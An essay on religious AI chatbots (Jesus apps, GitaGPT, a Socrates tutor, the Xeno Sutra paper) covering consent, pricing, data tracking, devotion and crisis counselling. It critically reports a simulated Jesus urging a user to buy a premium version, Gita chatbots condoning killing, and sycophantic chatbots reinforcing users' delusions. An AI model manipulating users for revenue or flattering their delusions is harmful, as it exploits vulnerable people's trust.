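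Many Christians believe that Jesus is alive. Israel My Glory's *Meet AI Jesus* quotes James Spencer of the D. L. Moody Center as saying, "Jesus is alive. He doesn't need AI to speak for Him." On that belief, a Jesus app speaks for a living person who never agreed to it. An atheist doesn't share this belief, but can understand why a believer might feel about a Jesus app as Leo did about his own avatar.

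Communities also see themselves as custodians of a teacher. The Self-Realization Fellowship, which Paramahansa Yogananda founded in 1920, wants an AI tool for its online teaching portal. In the Associated Press article *Need spiritual guidance?*, the monk Brother Govindananda says the order is taking its time to make sure the tool draws on Yogananda's teachings and does not make up answers. An order like this has records of the teachings and a strong reason to care about mistakes. But custodians should not have a veto over who speaks as the teacher. A church that could forbid anyone to speak as Jesus could also have silenced playwrights and reformers, and no single body could hold that power for all Hindus. Operators owe these communities a chance to examine the chatbot and an easy way to get errors corrected.

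### Money and attachment

Publishers sell Bibles and congregations pay their clergy, so there is nothing wrong with Peter limiting the free version of his app because, as Foust quotes him, "running AI infrastructure has a cost". Critics of charging have a better case when the price depends on how attached the user becomes.

Fifteen minutes a week with the Just Like Me avatar costs about $1,550 a year at $1.99 a minute, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Jesus App 'Just Like Me' Charges $1.99 Per Minute*. Chris Breed, the company's chief executive, said of its avatars, "They're your friend. You've made an attachment." He also says he wants to share a message of hope with young people, according to Manila Bulletin's *Faith-based tech boom is here* (2026). He may well mean it, but the company earns more when users are attached enough to keep talking, whether or not they gain hope. Half an hour with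 the avatar costs almost $60 at the standard rate, compared with 50 cents for Digital Deepak, an AI version of the self-help teacher Deepak Chopra, according to Religion News Service's *How Deepak Chopra's AI spirituality is hijacking spiritual hunger*. Live video is expensive to generate, but that probably doesn't fully explain a price about 120 times as high.

The *Didache*, a manual for early Christian communities, has a rule for visiting prophets. If one says under inspiration, "Give me money," nobody should listen to him unless he is asking on behalf of people in need. By this rule, nobody should listen to the simulated Jesus that urged Graham Martin to buy the premium version. The company can easily fix this by asking for payment in its own name, outside the conversation.

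Advertising makes what users reveal worth money. The store listing by Catloaf Software includes "User Content" among the data that may be used to track people across other companies' apps and websites. The category is broad, and the listing does not show that anyone sells prayers. But a person who confesses an affair to "Jesus" would hardly expect to have to check how that confession might be used. Catloaf Software's *Introducing "Text With Jesus"* also advertises the app as suitable for all ages, and children are less able than adults to tell a friend from a product.

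### Access, dialogue and devotion

Human teachers can be cruel, and chatbots are always available. Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, told the Associated Press about her niece, who died in a car crash at 27. The family arranged for the niece's mother to meet a well-known guru, who told her that the death was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. The family then turned to chatbots. "ChatGPT is not judging you," Vaidyanathan said. They have since found a kinder guru, but his time is limited.

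Shame keeps other people away. In Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*, Raihan Khan, who built QuranGPT as a student in Kolkata, recalls glimpsing users' questions during a software update. One man had caught his wife cheating, and someone else had asked, "Can I beat my wife?" The chatbot urged discussion and non-violence in both cases. In Christianity Today, an AI expert draws a comparison with medicine, where a problem drinker may answer a chatbot more honestly than he would a doctor. Caste can also be a barrier, as it was for the Bangladeshi man who used AI to get around it.

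These are strong reasons to offer people a machine that patiently answers questions about scripture, but weaker reasons to have it speak as a god. Vaidyanathan's family used ChatGPT, and an assistant like Ansari can answer embarrassing questions at midnight without adopting a persona. A defender of the persona therefore has to show that speaking as the teacher adds something. Vikas Sahu, who runs GitaGPT free of charge, says that it gives lonely people the encouragement a guru might give. He also asks, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" But the answers come from a model, which might steer people wrong, as earlier Gita chatbots did when they condoned killing.

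A chatbot that speaks as Socrates can help students learn by responding to what they say. Plato's Socrates complains in the *Phaedrus* that written words keep saying the same thing when you question them, and cannot defend themselves without their author. Students who must defend a definition of courage against the chatbot's objections practise what the dialogues were meant to teach. The chatbot has to disagree for this to work, and one that doesn't would imitate Socrates poorly even if every quotation were correct. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian at St. John's School of Theology in Minnesota, warns that chatbots tend to act as cheerleaders.

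Devotion also uses the imagination. In the sixteenth-century *Spiritual Exercises*, Ignatius of Loyola tells people on retreat to picture Christ on the cross and talk to him as one friend talks to another. This is a respected form of prayer, and from outside it resembles a conversation with a Jesus app. But Ignatius also tells the guide to explain only briefly, because people gain more from what they discover themselves. A chatbot that supplies Christ's half of the conversation does the part that Ignatius left to the person praying. Ilia Delio, a theologian at Villanova University, calls such chatbots "shortcuts to God" for a similar reason. An app that set the scene, read the Gospel passage and then stopped would be closer to Ignatius's method.

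Mark Graves, who directs the nonprofit AI and Faith, hopes AI will help produce new theology. He told Scientific American that there has been little new in the field for about 800 years, a claim that overlooks Luther, and that AI could help people break out of old patterns. He imagines one chatbot trained on Augustine and another on Thomas Aquinas, who lived some eight centuries later, discussing the nature of evil. The two might mostly agree, since Aquinas had read Augustine closely and adopted much of his account of evil. But Graves compares the machine to a novice or a child whose question makes an expert think again. His hope is modest and reasonable, because the theologians would know both authors well enough to catch mistakes and could benefit from a good question without treating the chatbot as an authority.

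Several makers say their products lead people to something beyond the product. In a press release that Rabey quotes, Alizabeth James calls the Jesus Interactive avatar "a doorway" to scripture, prayer and "the real Jesus", but Jesus Interactive's home page promises "Heaven at your fingertips", which sounds more like a claim that the avatar itself is enough. Catloaf Software says in a release carried by Religion News Service that its app should complement worship and pastoral guidance, not replace them. Outsiders could test these claims by checking whether conversations end by directing the user elsewhere, such as to a chapter of Mark or a nearby church, or by suggesting another topic to keep her talking.

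### The Xeno Sutra

In *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), Murray Shanahan, Tara Das and Robert Thurman ask whether a "sacred" text can have meaning and value if a machine wrote it. Shanahan is an AI researcher at Imperial College London who also works part-time for Google, Das is an independent researcher in Mysore, and Thurman is a scholar of Buddhism at Columbia University.

In April 2025 Shanahan had a conversation of about 13,700 words with OpenAI's o3 model. He began with theories of consciousness, moved on to role-play, and had the model imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha. He then asked it to recite a sutra, or Buddhist scripture, of such "alien beauty" that no living person could fully grasp it. He generated four versions and chose one for its striking imagery and apparent depth. Its twelve verses mix Buddhist ideas with physics and computing, and one reads, "What writes the writer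 who writes these lines?" The researchers searched the internet for 27 of its unusual phrases and found no match for 21, so the model was not simply copying.

Much of the paper is a Buddhist-style commentary on the poem. The researchers read its opening image of a "seed without center" as the human mind, whose private interior we take for granted. They think the whole poem evokes emptiness, the doctrine that nothing exists independently of everything else. They conclude that readers can find meaning and value in the text, but take no position on whether these come from the model, the human writings it learned from, the prompts or the readers.

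That makes the conclusion easy to accept, but also less remarkable. Shanahan had asked for something nobody could fully understand and picked the most promising of four attempts, which he and his colleagues then set out to interpret. Good readers will usually find meaning in a text chosen that way. In a stricter test, commentators would interpret a mix of machine-written and human verses without knowing which were which.

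The argument is easier to make in Buddhism because many Buddhists already accept scriptures of uncertain authorship. Shanahan and colleagues point out that many sutras clearly date from after the Buddha's lifetime, and that Tibetan Buddhists recognise "revealed treasures", hidden teachings discovered centuries later. They also cite a scripture in which the Buddha says nothing between his awakening and his death, yet everyone hears the teaching in a form that suits them. If the teaching does not depend on particular words from a particular speaker, a new text can express it, whether written by a person or a machine.

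A Muslim could not argue this way about revelation. The Quran condemns people who write a book with their own hands and then say that it comes from God (2:79), and Muslims believe that prophecy ended with Muhammad. Christians believe that God became a particular man in history who said and did particular things, so an invented saying changes the account of who he was. Christians can still value words that Christ never spoke, as they do those à Kempis wrote in his voice. A Muslim or a Christian could also find a machine-written meditation moving, but they could not count it as scripture just because it helped them.

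The Buddhist argument supports valuing a text but not attributing it to the Buddha. Shanahan and colleagues respect this limit by calling the Xeno Sutra fiction and not claiming that it is a sutra in any traditional sense.

Shanahan and colleagues also acknowledge the dangers, comparing this use of AI to "a potent, mind-altering drug". A chatbot can give users "a powerful sense of a presence", although there is no true voice behind the roles it plays. It also tends to please users, so if someone wants to believe that a godlike being has chosen them to deliver its message, the model may well help them believe it. Shanahan and colleagues recommend learning how the technology works and having regular "reality checks" with family, friends or human teachers, especially for psychologically vulnerable people. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes 43 cases in which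 conversations with AI had reinforced delusions, including the belief that the user was in contact with a higher power. These cases do not show how common the problem is. Someone who prays with a simulated Buddha every night may treat it as a companion, whereas Shanahan treated the model's reply as a poem to study.

### An actor, a tutor and a counsellor

The setting can determine whether these objections are decisive or trivial. The table compares an actor who plays Jesus on stage, a Socrates chatbot that a teacher uses in class, and a paid app in which Jesus counsels a person in crisis.

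| Feature | Actor playing Jesus | Socrates tutor in class | Private Jesus counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pretence | Yes, the whole audience knows | Yes, if the teacher explains it | Uncertain, and distress can weaken it |
| Fixed script | Yes | No, but the teacher can check the replies | No, and nobody else reads the replies |
| Advice about the user's own life | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Usually low | Moderate, since students are young | High |
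| Payment | A ticket, bought beforehand | The school pays | May rise with each minute |

A fixed script lets other people read what a performer will say and object to it. The villagers of Oberammergau in Bavaria have staged a play about Jesus's death since 1634. Jewish organisations criticised the text for blaming Jews as a people, and the village has revised it. A chatbot has no fixed script, so somebody has to supervise it while it talks.

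The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) accepts AI as a resource within an existing relationship between teacher and student, and prefers tools that prompt students to reach answers themselves. In a classroom, an AI tutor that speaks as Socrates can fit both descriptions. If it attributes one of Aristotle's ideas to Socrates, the teacher can have the class check the mistake against Plato's dialogues as an exercise. The same tutor would be riskier for a student alone at home who asked it whether life was worth living.

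Giving advice about a vulnerable person's own life makes the greatest moral difference, because a mistake can hurt them before anyone notices it. Changing one feature at a time shows this. If the actor left the stage, sat down beside a dying patient and improvised advice as Jesus, most people would be appalled, although he is human and charges nothing, so the machine is not the main problem. If the counselling app were free, its advice could do just as much harm, so charging for it only worsens an existing problem. If the app only read psalms aloud, few people would mind, because it would be little different from a recording. Shared pretence is necessary in all three cases, but it cannot make bad advice safe.

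In a crisis, even a genuine saying can be dangerous. "Come to me, all you who are weary" (Matthew 11:28) comforts most readers, but someone thinking of suicide could hear it as an invitation. The best argument for an app that counsels people as Jesus is that this person may have nobody else to talk to at that hour, and may trust Jesus more than a helpline. That is a reason for the app to keep talking, but it should drop the role, say that it is a machine, tell the person how to reach a human being immediately, and stop charging for the conversation.
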